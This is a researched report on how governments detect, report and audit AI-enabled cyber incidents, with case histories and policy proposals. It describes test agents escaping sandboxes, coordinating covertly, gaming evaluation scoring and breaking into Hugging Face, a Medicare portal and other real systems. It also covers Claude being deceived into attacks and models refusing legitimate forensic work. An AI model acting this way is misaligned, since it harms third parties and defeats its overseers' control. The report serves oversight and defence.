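# Government Early Warning and Third-Party Audits for AI-Enabled Cyber Incidents

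## What an AI-enabled cyber incident is and who handles it

An AI-enabled cyber incident is an intrusion, or harm to computer systems, in which an AI model carried out a material part of the work, whether or not a person directed it. Governments began to take such incidents seriously in 2025 and 2026, when attackers used AI models to break into companies and public agencies, and when models being tested at AI companies broke into outside systems with no attacker involved. Early warning and third-party audits help governments deal with these incidents. Early warning is information that reaches someone able to act on it before the harm occurs or spreads. A third-party audit is an independent check of an AI company's claims, controls and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information.

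### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something they aren't authorized to do, such as read another customer's records. An exploit is code that uses the flaw, and a patch is the maker's fix. A zero-day, the worst case for a defender, is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The name refers to the zero days that targets have to prepare, as Engadget explains in *Google announces its first-ever discovery of a zero-day exploit made with AI*.

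A patch protects only the users who install it, and some can't. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws. Version 8.1 and older received no official fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), so anyone running those versions had to upgrade or stay exposed.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and its developer is the company that trains it. Most customers reach a frontier model through the developer's service, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut off abusers. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) are public. Anyone can run or alter it on their own machines without the developer seeing. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task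 over many steps. For example, it might search a network, read what it finds, then write and run a program. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model away from other systems, though it sometimes fails to do so.

### Four kinds of incident

The definition takes in four rather different situations. They differ most usefully in who, if anyone, holds a record of what the AI did.

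An attacker may use a commercial model through its developer's service. In November 2025 the developer Anthropic reported that Chinese attackers had used its Claude model against about 30 companies and government agencies. The attackers had persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing, and it carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own, according to the law firm Paul Weiss in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. In this case the developer has a record of the attack. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (2026) that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on a platform where Anthropic's own staff look for abuse.

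An attacker may instead use an open-weight model or a public attack tool. The prominent example is ARTEX, a free program for automated security testing that appeared in July 2026 and that criminals and spies soon began using. ARTEX contains no model, so the user connects one. When the FBI examined ARTEX installations under attackers' control, it found mostly Chinese models, above all from the developer DeepSeek, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). No company has a log if the model runs on the attacker's own machine. A Chinese developer may well have one if the model runs on its service, but Egan and Nie point out that the US government has no working relationship with those companies.

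Some attacks use both commercial models and public tools. iAfrica reported in *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) that one attacker combined ARTEX with Claude agents against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. An investigator would find part of the record at Anthropic and would have to look for the rest on the attacker's servers.

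A developer's own agents may break into outside systems, as OpenAI's models did in 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The definition includes the words "whether or not a person directed it" to cover such cases. There is no criminal to find or motive to establish. The developer probably has a very full record of the incident, but it also has the most reason to be embarrassed by that record.

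Finally, AI may find a flaw that people then exploit by ordinary means. The attack itself may contain no trace of AI, and only the history of the flaw shows the connection. So far, attackers seem to exploit these flaws about as often as any others. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examined whether AI-found vulnerabilities were more dangerous than others. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities he could credit to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. The count includes only flaws that researchers disclosed and credited to AI, so it would miss any that an attacker found with a model and kept secret. It also stops at the end of June 2026, before ARTEX appeared.

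### Hard cases

The word "material" causes most of the difficulty. An operation in which the model did 80 to 90% of the work is easy to classify, and so is PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends the contents of a phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and receives instructions on what to press next. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) also describes a harder case, CANFAIL, malware from a group with links to Russia in which a model wrote filler code to disguise the working parts. The AI's contribution to CANFAIL was probably not material, unless the disguise was what got the malware past the victim's defences.

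A workable test is whether the incident would have happened at the same speed and scale without the AI model. Requiring the AI to have done something new would exclude nearly every incident. On 30 November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against government bodies and critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, the agency found that the agents changed how fast the attackers worked and how many organisations they could reach, but not their techniques or the flaws they targeted.

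The PHP flaws pass this test even if an attacker later typed every command by hand, because AI had done the part that made the attack possible. PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying weakness since 2024, but nobody could find a way to exploit it. Researchers with AI tools managed it within two weeks in August 2026. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Sagi Tzadik of the security firm Wiz, which later found the flaws independently, told WIRED that the bug had been of no use to an attacker, "at least, not a human one". It is unclear which of the four kinds such an attack would be. Amazon caught attempts to use the flaws before their publication but could not tell how the attackers had learned of them, as Mint reported in *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026). The attackers may have picked up a leak or used a model of their own.

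The PHP Foundation had seen no successful break-in by 24 October, while Amazon was already describing broad exploitation. The difference matters because a failed attempt is not an incident under the definition, though it is a very good warning. A zero-day exploit that Google found in the hands of a criminal group in May 2026 was also a warning rather than an incident, because the software's maker fixed the flaw before the group's planned mass attack. Google had no developer's log in that case, so it inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code, which contained tutorial-style comments, an invented severity score and textbook formatting. Engadget reports that Google had "high confidence" in the inference. That seems fair, but a more careful attacker would delete these traces.

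In other cases, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the attackers used AI. On 11 October 2026 hackers turned up the temperature in commercial refrigerators at about 700 sites across France, mostly supermarkets, and spoiled food worth millions. A month later France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*, France based this on the digital infrastructure behind the attack, a resemblance to the unit's earlier intrusions, and traces of Farsi. None of this evidence indicates whether the hackers used AI.

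Three days after the French announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the attackers had used a Chinese model. The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* quotes him speaking of 150 shops, well short of the French figure, which suggests he had not followed the case closely. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* objected that he had offered no public technical evidence. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the matter, but it was right about the lack of public evidence. Security experts had told Reuters that the attack looked easy, and some of the refrigeration units were running outdated software, so the hackers did not particularly need AI, though they may have used it.

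The cause of a similar failure on US military bases that summer is even less clear. By 9 November the Pentagon had not said whether it was a cyberattack, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026). AI involvement is undetermined in both cases, and any form governments use to collect reports of such incidents needs "undetermined" as an option.

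Egan and Nie wrote in February 2026 that the US government had no systematic way to tell whether an attack had involved AI. CISA's November alert shows that agencies can now recognise some cases. They seem to do this best when they get hold of the attackers' tool, as the FBI did with ARTEX. A victim's logs will mostly show familiar techniques, carried out unusually fast.

### The 2016 Australian census

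This uncertainty is not unique to AI. On the evening of 9 August 2016, the Australian census website failed while millions of people were filling in their forms, and it stayed closed for more than 40 hours. Egan and Nie use the episode to show how slow diagnosis can be, saying that it took months of investigation to find the mundane explanation. But some questions about the failure took much longer to answer than others.

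Investigators answered the most urgent questions overnight. By the early hours of 10 August, the Australian Bureau of Statistics and its contractor IBM had established that outsiders had flooded the census site with traffic and that nobody had stolen any data, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The conduct of the 2016 census*. A monitoring screen had prompted the fear of theft. It displayed each reading as 60 seconds of traffic, so when the flood delayed the readings, several minutes of traffic appeared as a single spike.

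The public took longer to learn why so small an attack had brought down a national system. On 10 August, the Australian Treasury (2016) said that an overloaded router had suffered a "hardware failure". In fact, IBM had misconfigured the router, which lost its settings when staff restarted it. This became public through a Senate inquiry in late October, eleven weeks after the event, as Bushell-Embling (2016) reported in *Reset router could have saved Census*. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *2016 Census Overview* still lists the episode under "Hardware Failure". Some people doubted for months that there had been an attack at all, and the prime minister's cyber security adviser, Alastair MacGibbon, was still arguing with them in October, according to iTnews' *Geoblocking wasn't enough to secure Census*.

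The parliamentary committee could not decide how to divide the blame between IBM and its subcontractors, and the attackers remain unknown.

The bureau closed the site without waiting for any of this. It was responding to what turned out to be a false alarm, but the committee later called the decision entirely correct, given what the bureau could see at the time. Once it no longer feared theft, the bureau kept the site shut until 11 August, when it was satisfied that the routers had a working backup and that the site could withstand another flood. Whether an attacker used AI is likely to be one of the questions that take longer to answer, since a victim can usually restore its systems without knowing.

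### Who does what

Two sets of public bodies share responsibility for AI-enabled cyber incidents, an older one that developed to deal with computer security and a newer one that deals with AI models.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| CISA (US) | Protects civilian federal networks, advises operators of critical infrastructure and helps victims limit the damage |
| FBI (US) | Investigates intrusions, collects evidence and disrupts the attackers |
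| National Security Agency, NSA (US) | Gathers foreign intelligence, protects military and intelligence systems and warns of serious flaws |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (US) | Tests AI models for the government |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Advises organisations on security and helps manage serious incidents |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests frontier models and studies their risks |
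| ENISA (EU) | Supports member states' cyber security authorities and helps them work together |
| AI Office (EU) | Supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act |
| National computer emergency response teams | Take in reports, issue alerts and help victims in their own countries |

Under a 2016 US presidential directive, the FBI leads on pursuing the attacker in a significant cyber incident, CISA leads on helping the victim, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. Warnings come from several agencies at once. The Indian Express reported in *PHP security alert* (2026) that when the PHP flaws became public, India's computer emergency response team issued a critical alert, and the NSA told organisations to take vulnerable systems offline if they could not patch them promptly.

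Handling an AI-enabled incident requires both the agencies that respond to cyber incidents and those that study AI models, but the link between them is weak. CISA and the FBI see the victim's network, while CAISI knows how models behave. Egan and Nie note that neither CAISI nor the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center has the power to demand evidence, and that investigating incidents is not the main work of either.

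### The sequence of a response

A response draws on warnings, reports, audits, investigations and mitigation. A warning comes before the harm occurs or spreads, to give people time to act. It can be useful even if it is vague or wrong. An incident report is a notice from a victim or developer to an authority that a defined kind of incident has occurred. It comes within hours or days, while the facts are still incomplete. CIRCIA, a 2022 US statute, sets a 72-hour limit for operators of critical infrastructure. Egan and Nie describe the statute's purpose as quick notification, so that officials can spot patterns across victims and send help.

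An audit checks whether a developer's controls exist as described. It doesn't require an incident and may take place every year or before a model is released. After an incident, an auditor can return to check that the promised repairs are in place. An investigation starts from the harm and works backwards to find out what happened and why, which may take months, as in the census case.

Coordinated mitigation means that several parties time their actions, such as patching software, blocking traffic or restricting access to a model, so that defenders act before attackers do. It comes last in the list because it draws on all the other items, but it often starts before them. OpenAI, outside researchers and the PHP maintainers worked on the PHP fixes for two months before the public heard of the flaws. They had planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th and the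 patches went out on the 21st.

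## How the incidents of 2025 and 2026 were noticed

The PHP maintainers had two months to prepare because friendly researchers reported the flaws to them. In the main AI-enabled incidents of 2025 and 2026, people learned of the break-ins only days, weeks or months after they happened.

### The Claude Code campaign

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. By Anthropic's account, its staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating its extent. They banned accounts as they found them and notified victims and the authorities. Anthropic disclosed the campaign to the public about two months after first noticing the activity. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. According to Paul Weiss, the group's targets included technology companies, financial institutions,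 chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

A defender looking for unusual techniques would probably have missed the campaign. Anthropic later gave it the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers used only about as many techniques as groups it rates as medium risk. The score was higher because an agent linked the stages of the attack, which was most visible in the attackers' sessions with Claude.

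### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had already seen parts of the problem three times, and the company later conceded that some of these early signals could have triggered a faster response.

The incident began during training on 8 May, when an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't reach tried to break into an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Within a week other agents were using the same service as an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the service, and a team inside OpenAI had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report.

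On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, and saw that agents were using the package service to communicate. The staff on call said the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The alert may not have worried them because a hacking test normally produces traffic that looks like hacking.

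The agents then overloaded the package service, which crashed late on 4 July. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, restricted what agents could do there and reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. The responders had repaired the server competently, but the leaders of incident response had not understood that large numbers of agents were cooperating.

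They also found another way to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

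Hugging Face was the first to recognise the intrusion. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a combination of these pointed to a break-in that had spread over a weekend. The company later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. Staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what had happened, which took hours rather than days. The first commercial models they tried refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

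Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI found the connection while investigating activity that had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. On 19 July, it received an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure. Responders following up on the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them, and it had found one of OpenAI's server names in its own investigation. OpenAI began containment on 20 July and made the incident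 public on 21 July.

In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This fairly describes the 19 July alert but overstates OpenAI's part in the discovery as a whole. Hugging Face had already contained and publicised the intrusion, and the two companies connected the activity to it only when they compared findings.

The remaining details came out over five weeks. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. On 26 August it published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk and colleagues published their report the same day.

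### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day, staff had found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then, Anthropic had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

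Claude could reach the internet without escaping the test environment. The environment belonged to Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for several developers, and a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left it online, although Claude's instructions described it as closed off. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, it published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. The registry's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the episode only from its own review.

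Models from Meta and Google also carried out intrusions during Irregular's tests. The press reported the Meta intrusion before the company confirmed it. According to CTV News, Meta confirmed on 5 August that a misconfiguration had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* also reported, based on one anonymous source, that the model had changed the victim's internal systems.

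Google took longer to disclose intrusions by its Gemini model. The model broke into three companies in May, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a public log of such cases. Google knew about the intrusions by July but confirmed them only on 18 September, after the newspaper contacted it. The company said it had not considered them worth disclosing because the model caused no harm and stopped each time it determined that the target was real. That may be true, but nobody outside Google had been able to check.

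The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had the same trouble a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran hacking tests with agents to which it had deliberately given internet access. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, and a stranger publicly warned the project's maintainers that the code was malware. The institute reported the episode on 4 August, a date that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. To the institute's knowledge, the unsanctioned actions failed and harmed nobody.

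Outsiders found other activity that OpenAI had not made public. By mid-September, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers had discovered that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis. Three of the four then reported that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software package registry. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites and also found edits by OpenAI agents, the earliest apparently from 12 May.

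In October Anthropic described further activity by its agents on websites it did not name. Two anonymous sources told the *New York Times* that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

The Australian government learned of a breach of its own system nearly three months after it happened. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending when a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, denied it access to some information. The agent got around the block, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered this in August, during the review it had begun after the Hugging Face incident, and told the Australian authorities on 10 September. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, informed the national cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI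 AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained about the delay. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that he also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed it. The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and file names, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Albanese had mentioned three other government-run sites that the agent might have affected, but its use of them turned out to be normal.

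### ARTEX

People carried out the attacks with ARTEX, and no developer could have announced them all. The tool's author meant it for authorised security testing, but the FBI later said criminals had been using it since at least August 2026, a month after its release. The tool became widely known through a series of break-ins at South Korean financial firms that came to light on 30 September.

Evidence that AI was used in the attacks emerged in stages. On 2 October, security researchers disclosed that the name ARTEX appeared in the page title of a server connected to the attacks. *Vụ 7 tổ chức tài chính Hàn Quốc bị tấn công*, a Vietnamese report from Kiến Thức, notes that this was grounds for suspicion but did not prove the attacker had used the tool. By 6 October, President Lee Jae Myung had said there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, according to Smalley's *South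 Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (2026). Researchers later found the attacker's own files, including records of sessions with AI models, which put the use of AI beyond reasonable doubt. The attacker has not been identified, and the researchers had only moderate confidence that the person was a Chinese speaker seeking money, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*.

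The author withdrew the code on 8 October, but copies were already circulating. On 5 November, according to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the security firm Check Point reported finding 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX's control panel, 1,608 of them still open to the public. Amazon had been recording ARTEX agents on decoy computers since 3 October. The largest operation it saw stole credentials for AI services and used them to pay for the search for more, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Ireland's cyber security agency has observed that such tools currently favour speed over stealth and so tend to trigger decoys.

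The FBI issued its advisory on 13 November, about three months after the first misuse it knew of and six weeks after researchers had publicly linked ARTEX to the Korean attacks. Agencies in other countries, including Switzerland and Ireland, also published advice that month. CISA followed on 30 November with an alert covering ARTEX and four similar tools: Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that the victims included federal civilian agencies and state and local governments. MeriTalk noted that CISA did not say how many incidents it had dealt with or name the federal agencies.

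Published figures for the damage conflict, and some reports are probably counting targets as victims. Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the FBI advisory reports that attackers gained access to more than 2,250 customer environments through ConnectWise, a backup provider. iAfrica describes the same number as attempts, of which the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 as successful. Microsoft attributed that attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, found that a Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. iAfrica reports that the group compromised at least nine organisations, whereas The Vanguard USA reports that about 140 were breached in 11 days.

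### The US federal breaches of November 2026

CISA's alert came out while news of break-ins at US federal agencies was spreading, but there is no public evidence that the alert explains the break-ins. *String of US Federal Breaches Widens*, a round-up of reporting by several outlets, does not attribute the break-ins to any attacker, give any sign that they were related or mention AI.

Officials confirmed two of the incidents. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects reports on suspicious payments, said an intruder had reached a limited subset of its systems. FBI Director Kash Patel said an investigation was under way into a hack of the National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces use. Neither agency disclosed what data the intruders had seen.

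The other reports rely mostly on anonymous sources. They concern an unclassified research system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and an Air Force cloud platform where, according to one source, the breach was minor. Few details are available about a further compromise at the Department of Agriculture. Some of these may be incidents CISA had in mind, but whether AI was involved in any of them has not been determined.

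### Who saw what, and how soon

| Case | Who noticed | First intrusion to discovery | Discovery to public disclosure | Did an authority hear before the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | Not public | About two months | Yes |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Five days at most; nine for OpenAI | Three days at most; one for OpenAI | Police heard by the day of the victim's announcement |
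| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in a review | About three months for the earliest | Six days | Anthropic's announcement mentions none |
| Meta's test, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public; the press reported it first | Not public |
| Google's tests, May 2026 | Google, by July | Two months or so | About two months | Not public |
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, in a review | About two months | Three to eight weeks | Yes, by two weeks |
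| South Korean financial firms, September 2026 | Researchers recognised ARTEX | Days | Almost immediate | Unclear |

An authority is known to have learned of the incident before the public in only two of these cases, and in the Medicare case the authority was also the victim. This leaves open whether any law required the developers to report sooner.

Several of the discoveries followed from Hugging Face's detection, which helped OpenAI to recognise what its agents had done. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its past records, and OpenAI's own review found the Medicare breach. OpenAI's alert of 19 July might have led to the same discoveries without Hugging Face, but OpenAI had already failed to act on three earlier signs. The records that Anthropic searched in two days had been available for months, but nobody had thought to check them.

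Even a developer that looks for misuse sees only its own platform. The attacker in South Korea ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, probably through a reseller, and used Claude, GLM and Grok for other work. Anthropic could in principle have seen someone asking Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data, while DeepSeek may have seen only a reseller's traffic. The researchers could connect the activity across these models because the attacker had left the files on open servers, which a more careful criminal would not have done.

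The Korean firms, by contrast, could see what was happening on their networks but not the model or the instructions behind it. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the attackers repeatedly probed systems for employees, contractors and loan agents rather than the core banking systems. Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, whereas AI agents are cheap enough to examine everyone closely. Many future victims may therefore see even less than the Korean firms did, because organisations that attackers used to ignore are probably the least likely to monitor their networks.

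Government agencies depend on the information that reaches them. CISA could describe the incidents it had responded to, but Australia's cyber security centre did not receive the report of the Medicare breach until 15 September, five days after OpenAI had told the Australian authorities. In its advisory, the FBI drew on an analysis of ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, but it also asked readers to send in technical traces of the tool. According to the FBI, some of the intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

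## Warning of a dangerous capability before release

When attackers move that fast, a warning prompted by an attack comes too late for the first victims. A government can gain time by basing its warnings on what a model can do. If a developer discovers that an unreleased model can break into the computers that run power stations, the operators may have months to fix the flaws before any attacker has a model as capable.

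In June 2024 two linked publications set out how the US could organise such warnings. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) presents the full design, which draws on interviews with 66 experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* is a shorter version for Congress. Both adapt a practice from computer security, in which whoever finds a software flaw tells its maker privately and holds back the details until a fix is ready.

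### From finder to defender

The process begins when a finder notices a dual-use capability, meaning one that could seriously endanger security or public safety but may also help defenders. The finder may be one of the developer's own testers, an evaluator the developer has hired, a government tester or an independent researcher. For cyber security, O'Brien and colleagues used the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It covers models that can automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. Many of the experts they interviewed thought such definitions were too vague for a company to be sure what it had to report.

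Whoever finds a dangerous capability then reports it to a government clearinghouse. Under the Federation of American Scientists plan, a report would list every dual-use test run on the model, the steps taken to limit the risk and the computing power used in training. Reporting would be compulsory for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which in 2024 meant a few large companies, and voluntary for everyone else. Computing power is only a rough guide to a model's capabilities, and better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less of it. The plan therefore calls for legal authority to change the threshold.

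A single clearinghouse gives a worried researcher one obvious place to report concerns. The plan for Congress put it in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, because that office was already receiving similar reports under Biden's order. The plan also warned that the next administration might overturn the order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. O'Brien and colleagues had left the choice open, listing CISA, the Department of Energy and the AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor) as alternatives. They estimated that 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually, or up to about four every working day.

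The clearinghouse checks each report and ranks it. O'Brien and colleagues suggested copying the system CISA uses to sort software flaws by the response they need, from "Track" (keep watching) through "Attend" to "Act". A capability's rank might depend on how much it could harm the public and how easily someone could exploit it. Officials would first have to agree on what words such as "high" mean, since one might take it to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000.

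For each type of risk, an agency chosen in advance would lead a working group of other agencies, companies and outside experts. CISA would lead on cyber threats to critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would send a report to the whole group at once. The most severe cases, such as a threat to hundreds of lives, would go to the National Security Council, and the public would be told last. Neither publication sets a deadline for the developer's first report, though O'Brien and colleagues cite CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline and a one-hour rule for federal agencies as precedents.

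They also imagine a case in which a developer finds, partway through training, that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the clearinghouse, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the tests and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws across several industries so that the operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a comparable model and attacks, but achieves very little.

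Everything goes right in this story. The paper acknowledges that the defenders succeed only if, while they work, attackers don't know the capability exists or can't get a model that has it.

### A second layer of safeguards

A newer proposal, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), is meant to ensure that somebody acts on the warning. It keeps the finders, clearinghouse and working groups, and adds a second layer based on Basel III, the international banking rules drawn up after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III requires banks with riskier assets to hold more capital, and the proposal would similarly require developers with riskier models to apply stronger safeguards.

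His proposal covers only models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than anything they have released. The clearinghouse would also look for patterns that no single company could see, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two companies' models within a short period. Three indicators would determine how strong a model's safeguards must be.

| Indicator | Calculation | What it estimates |
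|---|---|---|
| Effective Compute-at-Risk | Training compute × autonomy (0 to 1) × reach (0 to 1) | How much damage the model could do if it misbehaved |
| Cumulative Red-Team Hours | Each tester's hours × independence × level of access, added together | How hard people have tried to make it misbehave |
| Alignment Robustness Score | Consistency of safe behaviour in a standing set of tests, from 0 to 1 | Whether it behaves safely under pressure |

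In Mehta's invented example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations has an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, so its Compute-at-Risk is about 3.2 × 10²⁵. But the developer has only partly disclosed which tools the model can use, so autonomy might be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which double the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put the model in the strictest tier.

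The same model has had 1,680 hours of testing. The developer's own staff did 1,200 of them, which count as only 360 because the staff are not independent. Mehta also discounts the outside testers' hours because their access was limited, so the total is 588 hours, below the required 1,000. The model's robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The developer would have to restrict the model's network access, stop giving it to more users and submit to independent testing.

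Mehta says that the thresholds are illustrative and that he has run no experiments. Nobody knows whether two assessors would give the same model the same autonomy score, or whether a high robustness score predicts good behaviour outside the tests. Developers would have a strong incentive to choose values that make their models look safer, as banks have done with their own risk models, so he proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits.

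None of the three indicators measures skill at hacking, although a separate trigger would tighten controls at once if a model crossed a threshold in a dangerous-capability test. Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far, so a model's score falls when a rival releases something more autonomous, even though the model is as dangerous as before. A model in a sandbox would also score almost nothing for reach. Mehta sets a minimum value for capable models to allow for this, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably still have scored low until they got out. I think the discount for in-house testing is the most useful part, and a government could adopt it without the rest.

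### Developers' own thresholds

Developers already test for dangerous capabilities under their safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines two levels of cyber security capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

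The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, set different thresholds. One was for a model that could enable an amateur to carry out a severe attack, and another was for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. A model might therefore cross one company's threshold but not the other's. A clearinghouse that received reports from both companies would struggle to rank the reports, particularly since O'Brien and colleagues' interviewees said that one company's tests often don't transfer easily to another company's model.

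These thresholds mainly govern the company's own actions, and the company can change them. Mehta notes that Anthropic's earlier policies included commitments to pause, but that its 2026 rewrite replaced those commitments with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

### Testing under Executive Order 14409

The US government now has a way to access unreleased models that does not depend on developers' thresholds. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

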